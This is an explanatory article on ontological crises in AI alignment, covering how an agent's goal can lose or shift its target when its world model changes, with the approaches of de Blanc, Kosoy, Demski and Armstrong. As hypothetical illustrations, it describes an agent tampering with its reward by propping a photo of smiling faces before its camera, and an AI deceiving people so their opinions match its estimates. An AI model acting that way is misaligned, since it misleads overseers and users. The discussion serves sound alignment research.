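# Keeping an AI's goal on its intended target when its model of the world changes

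## How a goal depends on a model of the world

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal is defined in terms of a model of the world that the agent has stopped using. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) introduced the problem for artificial agents. People can face a similar problem, for example when someone who has sworn to defend the family honour comes to doubt that families have honour. Designers write an artificial agent's goal in terms that fit its model at the time, but the agent may later learn a better model in which those terms match nothing, or match several different things equally well. How to keep the goal on its intended object through such a change is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend.

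### Models, features and latent variables

An agent's world model is what it uses to predict its next observations and the effects of its actions. It may be a set of equations, a simulation or the learned weights of a neural network. A feature is a property that the model tracks, such as colour, pressure or "is a human". The model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. The ontology of chess, for example, includes pieces, squares and moves, but not the material the pieces are made of.

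An agent can observe some features directly, such as the brightness of a pixel in a camera image. It has to infer others, which are called latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) use the example of a die with an unknown bias. An agent can see the rolls but has to infer the bias that explains them. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that two agents can agree on every prediction about what they will observe while using quite different latent variables. A designer who checks only an agent's predictions therefore learns little about the latent variables in its model.

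A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. (A reward function, the usual term in reinforcement learning, typically scores single steps or situations.) Before it acts, an agent compares possible futures. Those futures exist only as states of its model, so the function that scores them has to take the model's features as inputs. The goal is therefore a function U: O₀ → ℝ, where O₀ is the set of states in the agent's ontology and ℝ is the real numbers. If the agent moves to a new ontology O₁, U is undefined on the new states until someone, or some procedure, extends it.

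One way to avoid this problem is to define the function on observations alone. The agent's sensors stay the same whatever it learns about physics, so a goal such as "maximise the number on the reward channel" stays defined. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent with unlimited computing power, works this way. De Blanc rejects the approach because a reward signal is only a stand-in for the changes in the world that the builders care about, and an agent may manipulate the signal. Nate Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, imagines an agent that gets reward whenever its video input shows smiling human faces. A capable agent would very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. A goal about the world therefore has to refer to latent variables, which are the parts of a model that can change most freely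 as the agent learns, because the data determine only the observations.

### The diamond example

The standard illustration is an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond seems easy to define precisely, as the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds (bonds made by sharing electrons) to four other carbon atoms. The example avoids the vagueness of human values, leaving only the difficulty that comes from the agent's model of the world.

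In Soares's version, from *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), the programmers and the agent both have an atomic model of physics. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, describes how the code might look. Each atom in the model is an object with an integer type, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects that have exactly four other type-6 objects on their lists. For a future containing a one-gram diamond, the count is about 5 × 10²².

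Then the agent finds that a nuclear model predicts its experiments better. The states of the new model consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. None of these has type 6, because the new model has no entry for atoms. Diamond still exists in the world, and in a sense it is still in the model, as a pattern of particles, but the function depends on a label that the new model lacks. Depending on how the programmers wrote it, the function either fails to run or returns zero for every future that the nuclear model describes.

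The zeros have an odd consequence. Suppose the agent gives the nuclear model a probability of 0.999999 and the old atomic model the remaining one in a million. Action A would produce a tonne of diamond if the nuclear model is right and nothing if the atomic model is right. Action B would produce nothing if the nuclear model is right and a single gram if the atomic model is. The agent multiplies each score by its probability and adds:

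- Action A: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 0 = 0
- Action B: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × (5 × 10²²) = 5 × 10¹⁶

The agent picks B because the function cannot find the tonne of diamond and so gives it no value. Soares describes this outcome, in which the agent is indifferent between all the futures it considers likely, so the tiny probability it assigns to other futures determines everything it does.

An agent in this position can keep the old model, drop the goal or reinterpret it.

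An agent that can't give up its old model may form bizarre beliefs to explain new evidence. Arbital describes an agent that can consider only universes built of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it cannot conclude that atoms have parts. Its simplest remaining explanation is that its universe contains an enormous computer, built of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what its webcam shows. It would then try to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and it is hard to guess what that would look like to us. Alternatively, the agent could predict with the nuclear model and use the atomic one only for scoring outcomes. That could work, but the agent would need a rule for translating each nuclear state into an atomic one, and such a rule is already a reinterpretation of the goal.

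An agent that dropped its goal would rate all futures alike, so it would have no reason to choose one action over another. That may be tolerable in a laboratory, but it is less tolerable when the agent is flying an aircraft. Complete indifference is also hard to arrange. As the arithmetic shows, an agent that scores nearly every future at zero will still act to pursue an improbable future that scores higher.

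Most people would expect a sensible agent to reinterpret its goal. It would learn that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and the electrons around it, and that a covalent bond is a pair of shared electrons, and it would go on counting as before. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and treats a general formula for it as an open problem. Even in this easy case, the old goal's "type 6" doesn't settle whether a carbon-14 diamond counts. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12, but it has two extra neutrons and is radioactive. The answer matters because half of the diamond's carbon-14 would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The article compares this to deciding how much chimpanzees matter, for people whose concern developed around whole human minds and who then learn that minds have parts. In both cases, choosing a new definition is partly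 a choice about values.

The agent could ask its programmers, but it would have to find them first. If its instructions describe programmers as things built of carbon atoms, it faces the same problem in identifying them.

### Is the example too artificial?

People's goals stayed more or less intact after the discovery of the atomic nucleus, which is some reason to think that the diamond story exaggerates the problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) suggests that this is because everything people value exists in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, so a revolution in low-level physics doesn't change those values. On this view, an agent with goals at the right level would be fairly safe from surprises in low-level physics.

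This reply is good but incomplete. Demski and Garrabrant remark in a footnote that they would like to be able to say what happens when the high level shifts. *Concept Extrapolation*, by Matija Franklin, Rebecca Gorman and colleagues (2023), gives the definition of death as an example of such a shift. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and went along with all the other signs of being dead. Heart surgery broke that correlation without any new physics, and a police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Arbital adds that a learning agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovers anything about what diamond is made of. If a function searches the model for a particular label, a change of internal format is as damaging to it as a scientific revolution.

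### Three kinds of change

Discussions of the subject often run together three events that call for different remedies.

Even when its features stay the same, the agent may meet inputs unlike those it saw in training, which machine-learning researchers call out of distribution. Suppose the diamond agent learned its goal from diamond crystals and lumps of graphite, and then encounters neopentane, a volatile hydrocarbon. Every neopentane molecule has a central carbon atom bonded to four others, so the utility function scores one point per molecule. If neopentane is easier to make than diamond, the agent will fill tanks with it. This happens without any change in the agent's model, because the definition of diamond was looser than it seemed and the training examples didn't reveal this.

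The agent may instead add features to the ones it has. Suppose it still treats atoms as basic but learns to weigh them, so its model now records each atom's mass as well as its type. The old function still runs, and because it ignores mass, it counts carbon-14 along with other carbon. The programmers never had to decide whether it should ignore mass, and their examples may all have been consistent with both "all carbon" and "carbon of the usual mass."

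In the remaining case, new features replace the old ones, as when protons, neutrons and electrons replace atoms. Stuart Armstrong, in his slides *“Generalised” models*, lists larger examples from the history of physics: elements, natural motions and celestial spheres for Aristotle; force, mass and acceleration for Newton; curvature and space-time for relativity; infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces for quantum mechanics. A goal about natural motions has no obvious counterpart in Newton's terms. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether one theory's terms reduce to those of its successor or are incommensurable with them, meaning that the two have no common measure. Rao Pärnpuu (2016) considers both ideas for artificial agents in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*.

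The distinction between adding features and replacing them depends partly on how the modeller describes the change. A modeller can always describe a replacement as one very large model that contained both sets of features from the start and moved its probability from one set to the other. Under either description, the change matters for the goal if the agent's predictions no longer depend on the features the goal mentions.

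### Three questions about the goal

After any of these changes, one can ask whether the agent still has a goal, whether that goal has its intended referent, and whether the referent was a good thing to aim at. The referent is the thing in the world that a concept or goal is meant to be about, here diamond. An agent whose utility function returns zero for every future has effectively lost its goal. The neopentane producer has a definite goal, but it is about the wrong thing. An agent that correctly reinterprets "carbon" and converts the planet into diamond has kept its goal and its referent, but the result is catastrophic because diamond was a bad thing to aim at.

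Greater intelligence does not automatically correct what an AI's goal refers to. Soares notes that people understand why natural selection made sex pleasurable and do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. Similarly, an AI could work out exactly what its programmers meant by "carbon" and keep counting type-6 objects, unless they had built it to act on what they meant.

The problem bears on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. A highly intelligent agent will have revised its model of the world many times, so it needs some way to keep a fixed and arbitrary goal, such as making diamond, on the same target through those revisions.

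### The main positions

Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe the general task as finding the ontology of a given goal inside a given world model. De Blanc maps the states of the new model to those of the old one and scores each new state by the old states it maps to. Armstrong's work on model splintering begins with detection, so that a system can register when a change of model has left its goal with several conflicting continuations. Concept extrapolation means trying to extend a concept or goal in the way its users intend, even in extreme cases. The *Concept Extrapolation* page of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, gives the example of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields. *The Pointers Problem* starts from the observation that human values concern latent variables in human models,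 which may correspond to nothing in an AI's model. Wentworth and Lorell look for the conditions under which a concept is sure to translate. Another approach leaves the ambiguity unresolved for now and has the agent prefer actions that are acceptable on every reading of its goal. A question raised in the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* challenges all attempts to automate the choice of reading: if the choice requires an understanding of human values, where did the information about those values come from?

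## Translating a goal by matching the old model to the new one

An agent could carry its goal into a new model by working out which old states each new state corresponds to, then scoring the new state as it scored the old ones. With a general procedure for this, programmers would need to understand only the model they wrote the goal for, and the agent could learn others that no human can read. De Blanc proposed such a procedure in 2011. Later writers have tried to relax its assumptions, or have doubted that any fixed procedure should decide how a goal is translated.

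### Matching models by what they predict

The procedure applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives an observation. The table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state after action x. The table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's old model O₀ and new model O₁ have the same possible actions and observations.

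The translation is a function φ from new states to old ones. It can split a new state between several old ones, for example half to one and half to another. The translated utility function, U∘φ, applies φ and then U, so each new state gets the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by their shares.

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants the choice to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states makes no difference. If the models are identical apart from the names, φ should match them exactly, and if they are almost identical, φ should match them almost exactly. De Blanc expects the two models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

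To measure how good a match is, de Blanc adds a function φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones. (Despite its name, it need not exactly reverse φ.) The agent can now predict the effect of an action in two ways. It can use the new model directly, or it can translate its state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the result back. With a good translation the two predictions nearly agree. The same should hold with the models swapped, and a state and its translation should lead the agent to expect nearly the same observations. The procedure looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise the total disagreement:

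Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, summed over all the states. It is zero when the distributions agree. (The printed formula has an extra factor in the two terms with A, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The paper's description in words implies the form above.)

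### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tried the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for that cell and 0 for the others.

The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. Most people would say that it should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, it might stop one step short, which is where the fourth cell is if one counts from the left. A simple search program started from random values and kept making small improvements to φ and φ⁻¹. It got stuck in several different places, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

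| Cell in the new model | Matching cells in the old model | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (share 0.503) and 3 (share 0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

So the agent goes to the right end. The match is poorer in the middle of the corridor. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but the new cell 3 comes back as cell 3 with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to come back as cell 2 or cell 4. If the goal had been to stand in the old cell 2, the new cell 2 would score 1 and the new cell 3 about a half. The half is a compromise the procedure makes because the goal's meaning is unclear in the new model. It doesn't measure uncertainty about the corridor, since the agent isn't unsure of any fact about it.

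The corridor is also an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. The same observation identifies the goal state in both models, so a goal about observations alone would have worked just as well. Goals about latent variables are harder to translate. Suppose both models include a sealed box that holds either gold or lead, and the agent wants it to hold gold. A button swaps the contents, but nothing the agent can observe depends on which metal is inside. The gold and lead states differ only in their names, which the procedure ignores. Exchanging gold and lead in φ and φ⁻¹ therefore leaves the total disagreement unchanged, and the procedure cannot distinguish a translation that preserves the goal from one that reverses it.

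De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, covers only this class of models, and would need too much computing power for large ones. For example, a model with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, so a φ between two such models has about a trillion entries. De Blanc leaves open how to deal with continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents that acquire new sensors or motors.

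*How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* argues more generally that simple toy models are very unhelpful for this problem, though it accepts that starting with easy problems is usually a good idea. Its example is a diamond-making agent that has only ever encountered carbon-12 and could respond in several ways when it gets access to some carbon-13. A similar objection applies to the corridor example, because a rule that finds the right end of a longer corridor may still be useless when the goal's terms no longer fit the world.

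### What people did with heat

De Blanc also mentions an agent that must keep a region at a particular temperature. Its first model describes temperature as the movement of atoms, but it then switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. People went through a similar change when they learned what heat is.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake, not only for the pleasant feeling. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and some of the species conclude in despair that heat does not exist. The article argues that heat exists and has parts, just as a sock exists and consists of threads. Someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter before the discovery should still prefer it afterwards. The general rule is that when X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default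 feel about Y as we felt about X.

Arbital offers this rule as a norm, and the despairing conclusion as a rival norm. Physics shows that heat consists of moving particles, but not that only things without parts can be valuable. Consistency can't settle the dispute, because an agent that had stopped caring about warmth would be as consistent as one that cared about the motion of particles. Arbital therefore appeals to the intuitions of people who are still confused, to whom a utility function that is zero everywhere doesn't seem a sensible result. It concedes that the word "should" in its rule may need the same treatment as heat, since many people think of rightness as a basic property of the universe, and says that this could be called either circular or self-consistent.

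The rule still requires someone to say which Y replaces X. Suppose the species had valued the heat of a fireplace and the "heat" of chilli peppers as one thing, then learned that they have different causes. It might go on valuing both, or it might decide it had never really cared about chilli. De Blanc's procedure would settle this. If the old model has one state for "warm" and both new states match it equally well, φ gives both the old state's full value.

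The right translation may also depend on how someone acquired a goal. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and built a moral theory on the idea that caloric was good. They could look for the closest thing to such a fluid, perhaps electricity, or they could give up on warmth. Arbital suggests that they go back to the feeling they had before they adopted the false theory, and apply it to the true account of heat.

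De Blanc's procedure might well give the same answer, because it matches states by their effects. Ice melts near a hot body whether one thinks the body is full of caloric or fast particles. Other cases have no such match, such as Arbital's example of someone who thinks goodness is whatever God wants and then stops believing in God. Going back to earlier feelings has its own dangers. Christian theology seems to have contributed to the rise of opposition to slavery, so a nonbeliever who discarded every moral view with a factual mistake in its history might discard opposition to slavery too. Arbital lists several policies on which moral theories to keep but does not choose between them.

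### A base model that stays fixed

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, proposes setting up the translation before the agent learns anything. The goal is defined on a base model that never changes. Every hypothesis the agent can consider is a more detailed version of the base model, with an interpretation map ι from its states to those of the base model. If r is the reward function on the base model, the reward under any hypothesis is r∘ι. This has the same form as U∘φ, but the agent doesn't have to search for a map after its old model has failed. De Blanc had a similar arrangement in mind for practical use, in which the goal would already be translated into a family of models when the programmers switched the agent on.

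An ordinary model would be too specific, because its predictions would conflict with those of better hypotheses. For each state and action, Kosoy's base model instead gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next, without indicating which is right. A hypothesis counts as a version of the base model if its predictions fall within these sets once ι has translated them.

For the diamond goal, the states of the base model could record carbon atoms and the bonds between them, and r could count the atoms bonded to four others. The base model would contain very little about how bonds form or break. Under the atomic hypothesis, ι reads off the atoms and bonds. Under the nuclear hypothesis, it picks them out as patterns of protons, neutrons and electrons.

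The agent can now become almost certain of the nuclear model and still identify diamond. In the earlier choice between a probable tonne and an improbable gram, it now makes the tonne, whose expected score is about 5 × 10²⁸, compared with 5 × 10¹⁶ for the gram.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, worried that such a loose model would make an agent far too cautious. If people had reasoned this way from their intuitive physics, they might have feared that any strange experiment could destroy the world. Kosoy answered that the agent also uses hypotheses much more specific than the base model, and can learn from experience which of them to believe.

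The base model itself could be wrong, but Kosoy answers that it has enough freedom to fit many possible worlds. For example, if the base model contains no theory of how chemical bonds form, a mistake about bonding can't spoil the goal.

This works better for mistakes about how things behave than for mistakes about what exists. The agent can consider only hypotheses that have a map to the base model. If the true physics had no acceptable map, the agent could never believe it and would have to explain its observations in some bizarre way, like the agent that could conceive only of classical atoms. Programmers could reduce this risk by making the base model less specific, but then more maps would qualify. If the base model specifies only a quantity called "diamond", a map that sets that quantity to the amount of helium is as acceptable as one that sets it to the amount of diamond.

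Even with a carefully chosen base model, observations will not be able to decide between some readings of the goal. Suppose two hypotheses contain the same nuclear physics, but one's map counts carbon-14 as carbon and the other's does not. They predict the same observations, so no experiment can favour either. An agent that starts with 60% on one and 40% on the other will keep that ratio for ever. Its programmers will have decided how the agent treats carbon-14 when they chose the starting probabilities, perhaps without noticing. Kosoy acknowledges that what can be guaranteed about learning is an open question when hypotheses predict the same observations.

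Kosoy has also worked on approaches that need no fixed base model of this kind. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* assigns rewards to states defined by their observable consequences rather than to abstract labels in a model. Two models that predict the same consequences give the same reward, so the agent has nothing to translate. The drawback is that the agent can't prefer gold to lead in the sealed box, because the two have the same observable consequences.

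*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, lets the ontology of physical states vary between hypotheses. Each hypothesis covers computations as well as physical states, and a mathematical operation determines which computations the physical universe is running. A goal about computations can then survive a complete change in the AI's model of physics. This is promising for goals about minds, if minds are computations, but it is less clear how it would help with goals about diamonds. Kosoy is also unsure whether applying the framework to humans is reasonable.

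### Should a fixed rule choose the translation?

Demski objects to imposing any general matching rule from outside. People have preferences about how their goals are reinterpreted, so an AI that applied a fixed rule might reinterpret a goal in a way they would reject.

The argument begins with an ideally rational agent and an AI that is trying to help it. The AI could translate the agent's utility function into its own, better model and then maximise it, but the agent may not think that the AI's model is better. If the AI believes that the moon is blue cheese, and the agent doesn't trust this belief, the AI could make plans that the agent doesn't trust, even if it has the utility function exactly right. Demski therefore proposes that the AI use the agent's prior as well as its utility function. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent starts with, and it determines what the agent would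 conclude from any evidence. Demski thinks that nothing is lost this way, because if the agent would come to trust the AI's learned model, an AI with the agent's prior would trust it too.

Kosoy agrees that the AI should use the user's prior, and asks how the AI can then do better than the user if both have the same goal and prior. Kosoy answers that the AI has different actions and observations available. In particular, it could have access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider a richer range of hypotheses.

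The idea sounds much worse when the agent is a human with many false beliefs, and an earlier version of it met strong resistance. Demski responds that the AI should learn the prior that people would endorse on reflection, which may differ a good deal from the one they have. People often find that something they value doesn't exist in the form they thought, and they have opinions about good and bad ways of dealing with that. The AI would learn those standards rather than simply copy what people do.

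Demski uses depression as an example in *The Pointers Problem*. People talk about it as if it were a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a group of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might model each of these problems in detail and have no variable for depression, while the people it is meant to help want to get rid of depression and can only think of it as a single condition. The AI would fail them if it merely convinced them that they had recovered, and it would do a poor job if it used their cruder model instead of its own.

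Demski calls translating between the two models "close but not quite right" as a solution. A good translation may not exist, and in that case the AI should not settle for the least bad one. Demski would have the AI use models that track what people care about, as judged by people's own standards. The AI could still know more than people do, just as someone can trust a leading psychiatrist to judge how depressed a patient is better than they could themselves. But the AI's estimates have to track the depression itself rather than people's opinion of it, because an AI can also make people's opinions match its estimates by deceiving them.

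In a harder example, people explain most of their morality, including honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives, as ways to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learn that there are no ghosts, they could keep the values and drop the explanation. They could instead drop every value they had justified by ghosts and keep the rest, such as beauty and dancing. Or they could try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway. *The Pointers Problem* suggests that they would need philosophical help and might not trust their own first reaction. It is hard to see how comparing a world with ghosts to a world without them could settle the choice.

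Kosoy expects less from philosophy here. Demski once asked how to combine the values of someone who thinks partly in terms of individual utility, like a classical economist, and partly in terms of good and bad energy, like a hippie. Kosoy saw no reason to expect a mathematical theory of rationality to reconcile the two. In Kosoy's view, people are only partly coherent, and an AI should learn how their preferences change over time as it would learn any other fact. Demski's AI would also have to learn which of those changes people would endorse. That is harder to observe, but without it the AI could not tell whether someone's preferences changed because they thought carefully or because they were worn down or misled.

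Wentworth replied to Demski that the objection mixes together several claims. He accepts that some concepts, such as ghosts, have no counterpart in a better model, and that there is no obviously correct way to handle them. But he disagrees that there is probably no general way to match models, and thinks one is probably achievable if the method can report an error instead of returning a wrong match. He expects such errors to be fairly rare, based on a theory about which concepts different minds will share. He thinks solving this much would greatly improve the chances of aligning AI, although the best solution would still need the kind of philosophy Demski has in mind. In a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, he agrees that at some level an AI will have to use models that track what people care about, as those people see it.

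It therefore matters a good deal whether a method can detect when it has failed. De Blanc's procedure returns the best match it finds, however bad that match is. An agent could treat a large remaining disagreement between the models as an error, which would catch some goals that have no counterpart in the new model. This check would miss the chilli pepper and carbon-14 cases, because the models match well there. To catch those, the agent would have to notice that the old goal fits more than one new goal.

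## Model splintering and how to detect it

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong proposed a way for an AI to notice that its old goal fits more than one new goal. He uses the term "model splintering" for a change of model after which a concept or goal can be extended in several conflicting ways. Honour is one of his examples. In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah wrote that people in the past might have had a reward function with a term for honour, but the concept has since split into several more specific ideas, and it isn't clear how a reward for honour should apply to them. Armstrong lists reputation, a code of conduct, chastity, vengeance and nobility of soul among these ideas.

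Armstrong imagines that Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase honour. Most people in an honour culture would have felt that honour was a single, definite thing. Using modern concepts instead would not have solved Homer's problem, because those will splinter too. Happiness, for example, currently goes along with friends, health, a sense of identity and a biological brain. An AI could create beings with only some of these, and people would then have to decide whether to call them happy.

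Other concepts have a single clear successor. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong says there was really only one way to carry inertial mass over from Newton's physics to relativity. Temperature has two successors, the quantity that physicists define from energy and entropy, and the feeling of hot and cold. Armstrong places all such changes on a continuum, from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to an extreme change of ontology, after which it may be quite unclear what to do.

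### Why study the step between models

Armstrong thinks that the step from one imperfect model to the next matters most for goals, and that many theories of learning leave it out. These theories describe an ideal learner and are then used to assess how closely a real system approximates it.

AIXI illustrates his point. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, initially gives shorter programs more probability, and rules out programs that its observations contradict. Suppose AIXI has only seen things that classical physics explains, and then sees the results of quantum experiments. Probability moves from programs that simulate classical physics to programs that simulate quantum physics. But AIXI moves probability between programs all the time, and its algorithm doesn't mark this shift as unusual. This causes no problem for AIXI, because its reward is one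 of its observations. An agent with a goal about diamonds could undergo the same change without any warning that its goal had stopped referring to anything.

Armstrong also doubts that there is an ideal to approximate for human values. Some philosophers hope to discover the correct moral system and others hope to construct one, but nobody has a version that a programmer could implement. People have moral rules of thumb and some sense of how to extend them well to new cases.

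A complete answer may also be more than anyone needs. People don't have to decide how to treat a race of willing slaves if they never create one. And a supposedly complete list of possible worlds may still leave out the real one, for example if physics turns out to allow some form of time travel. Kosoy's agent has this problem if the true physics has no acceptable map to its base model.

Armstrong thinks the hard part is working out what to do about a feature missing from the agent's model. He accepts that one can always describe a change of model afterwards as a shift of probability within one larger model, but the agent did not have the missing feature when it needed it.

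When an agent adjusts its goal one step at a time, the goal can end up far from where it started even if each step is reasonable. Armstrong's agent has no fixed base model to check its goal against, so it needs a substitute.

### Models, refinements and refactorings

Armstrong's formalism is meant to cover almost any kind of model, from a gas law to a neural network. He writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}:

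- F is the set of features. Each has a label, such as "temperature", and a set of possible values, such as the positive numbers.
- E is the set of environments, which are the combinations of feature values that the model covers.
- Q gives probabilities. Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that the environment is in the set E₁, given that it is in the set E₂.

The labels have no meaning by themselves. Temperature and the frequency of light both take positive numbers as values, so apart from their names they are the same feature. Q distinguishes them by how it relates them to other features. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a critique by a category theorist, points out that two sets of equations with the same predictions count as the same model, and describes this as an advantage because it avoids an arbitrary choice of notation.

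The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is an example. The features are pressure P, volume V, temperature T and the amount of gas n, while R is a constant. E contains ordinary temperatures and pressures, where the law works well for all common gases. Q gives the value of any feature from the other three.

The van der Waals equation is more accurate than the ideal gas law, and it differs from gas to gas. To express it, Armstrong adds a feature for the volume that a mole of the gas's own molecules takes up. (The full equation also needs a number for how strongly the molecules attract one another.) For a mole of gas in a 25-litre container at 300 kelvin, the two equations agree to within half a per cent. In a one-litre container at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres, whereas the van der Waals equation gives about 24.3 for nitrogen and 22.1 for carbon dioxide. The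 new model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} can therefore cover conditions outside the old model's range.

A map q connects the two models. It takes each environment in E*₀, a part of E*, to an environment in E, and every environment in E has at least one counterpart in E*₀. Here q simply drops the new feature, so a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure both map to "a litre of gas". To compare the models, one puts the old model's questions to the new one:

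Q*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

In this formula, q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of all new environments that map into E₁. M* is a refinement of M if Q*₀ is at least as good as Q by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity.

Now suppose the AI has a reward function R on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the new model such that, for every environment e* in E*₀,

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

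This looks like de Blanc's translated utility function, U∘φ, except that φ gives a score to every new state, while q covers only part of the new environments. The equation doesn't restrict R* outside that part, so there can be many refactorings, each an interpretation of the old goal.

Whether the goal can splinter therefore depends on which environments E*₀ includes. When the diamond agent learns to weigh atoms, the programmers could let q drop the mass from every new environment. Every refactoring would then have to score carbon-14 diamond like any other diamond, and the goal could not splinter. They could instead limit E*₀ to the sorts of diamond in their original examples. If none of those contained carbon-14, the score of carbon-14 diamond would be left open, and the goal could splinter. This narrower choice avoids assuming that a new feature is irrelevant just because it is new.

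The formalism also takes q as given, which is reasonable when the new model keeps the old features and adds others. But when protons, neutrons and electrons replace atoms, someone still has to work out which patterns of particles correspond to which atoms. De Blanc tried to solve this matching problem.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong's main example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Disguised Queries*, in which a worker sorts two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain the metal palladium. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium.

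Suppose programmers want an AI to count rubes and train it on 100 rubes and 100 bleggs. "Count red things" and "count cubes" both give 100 and agree with the labels on every object. So does any weighted sum of the counts of red, smooth, cubic and non-glowing things, as long as the weights add up to 1. Some weights can be negative. Armstrong's example adds 1 for a cube, ½ for a smooth surface and ½ for not glowing, then subtracts 1 for being red.

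Next, the AI meets red eggs that are otherwise like bleggs, and blue cubes that are otherwise like rubes. The scores per object are:

| Object | Count red things | Count cubes | Armstrong's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube (rube) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue egg (blegg) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red egg | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Adding 30 red eggs and 10 blue cubes to the training objects gives totals of 130, 110 and 90. Adding 20 of each instead makes all three totals 120, even though the readings differ on each of the 40 new objects. A detector that compared only totals would miss these differences, so it has to compare the readings object by object or check what each reading would lead the AI to do.

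Armstrong takes the second approach in a later post, *Reward splintering for AI design*. Each candidate reward function r gets a fit, f(r) = exp(−d(r,R) − c(r)). Here d measures how far r departs from the training labels, and c measures how complicated r is. A simple function that matches the labels has a high fit. Let m(r) be the highest expected score by the standard of r that the AI could achieve if it tried. The measure of splintering is

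Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r)

where both sums run over all the candidates. The first term is what the AI could achieve if it could pursue each candidate separately. The second is the best it can do with a single plan for the weighted mixture. The difference is never negative, and it is large when the candidates call for different plans.

For example, suppose that "count red things" and "count cubes" each have a fit of ½. In a day, the AI can make 100 red eggs, 100 blue cubes or 60 red cubes, which are harder to produce. The AI could score 100 on either candidate alone, so the first term is 100. The best plan for the mixture is to make 60 red cubes, which scores 60. The measure is therefore 40. If the AI could make 100 red cubes just as easily, the measure would be zero. The two candidates would still score red eggs differently, but the AI would have no reason to make any.

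When the measure passes a threshold, the AI registers that its reward has splintered. It could then ask people for more labels or act more cautiously. Someone has to choose the threshold, and the choice depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score doubles the measure. If rewards have no upper limit, a few fairly simple candidates that give huge scores to incompatible things could dominate both sums, because a short formula can specify an enormous number.

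### New features, new situations and the order of learning

An AI can learn a great deal about the world without splintering its goal. If it learns to see shape as well as colour, but every object is still a red cube (a "rube") or a blue egg, "count red things" and "count cubes" still give the same total. Learning to distinguish red from reddish purple isn't a problem either, provided all the reddish-purple objects are clearly rubes. The new version of the goal counts both colours.

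*Reward splintering for AI design* makes the same point with an AI whose reward is 1 when a person clicks "I'm happy with that interaction" and 0 when they click "I'm disappointed". The AI learns to recognise people who were in a good mood beforehand, which helps it predict the clicks but gives it no reason to doubt that clicks are what it should maximise. Then it learns to recognise smiles, which match the clicks almost perfectly in the training data, so either could be the basis of the reward. Armstrong says that the rewarded feature has splintered but the reward has not, because an AI that maximised smiles would also maximise clicks. The reward splinters only when the AI finds cases where smiles and clicks differ, such as people who smile and leave before the survey, or bored people who click at random.

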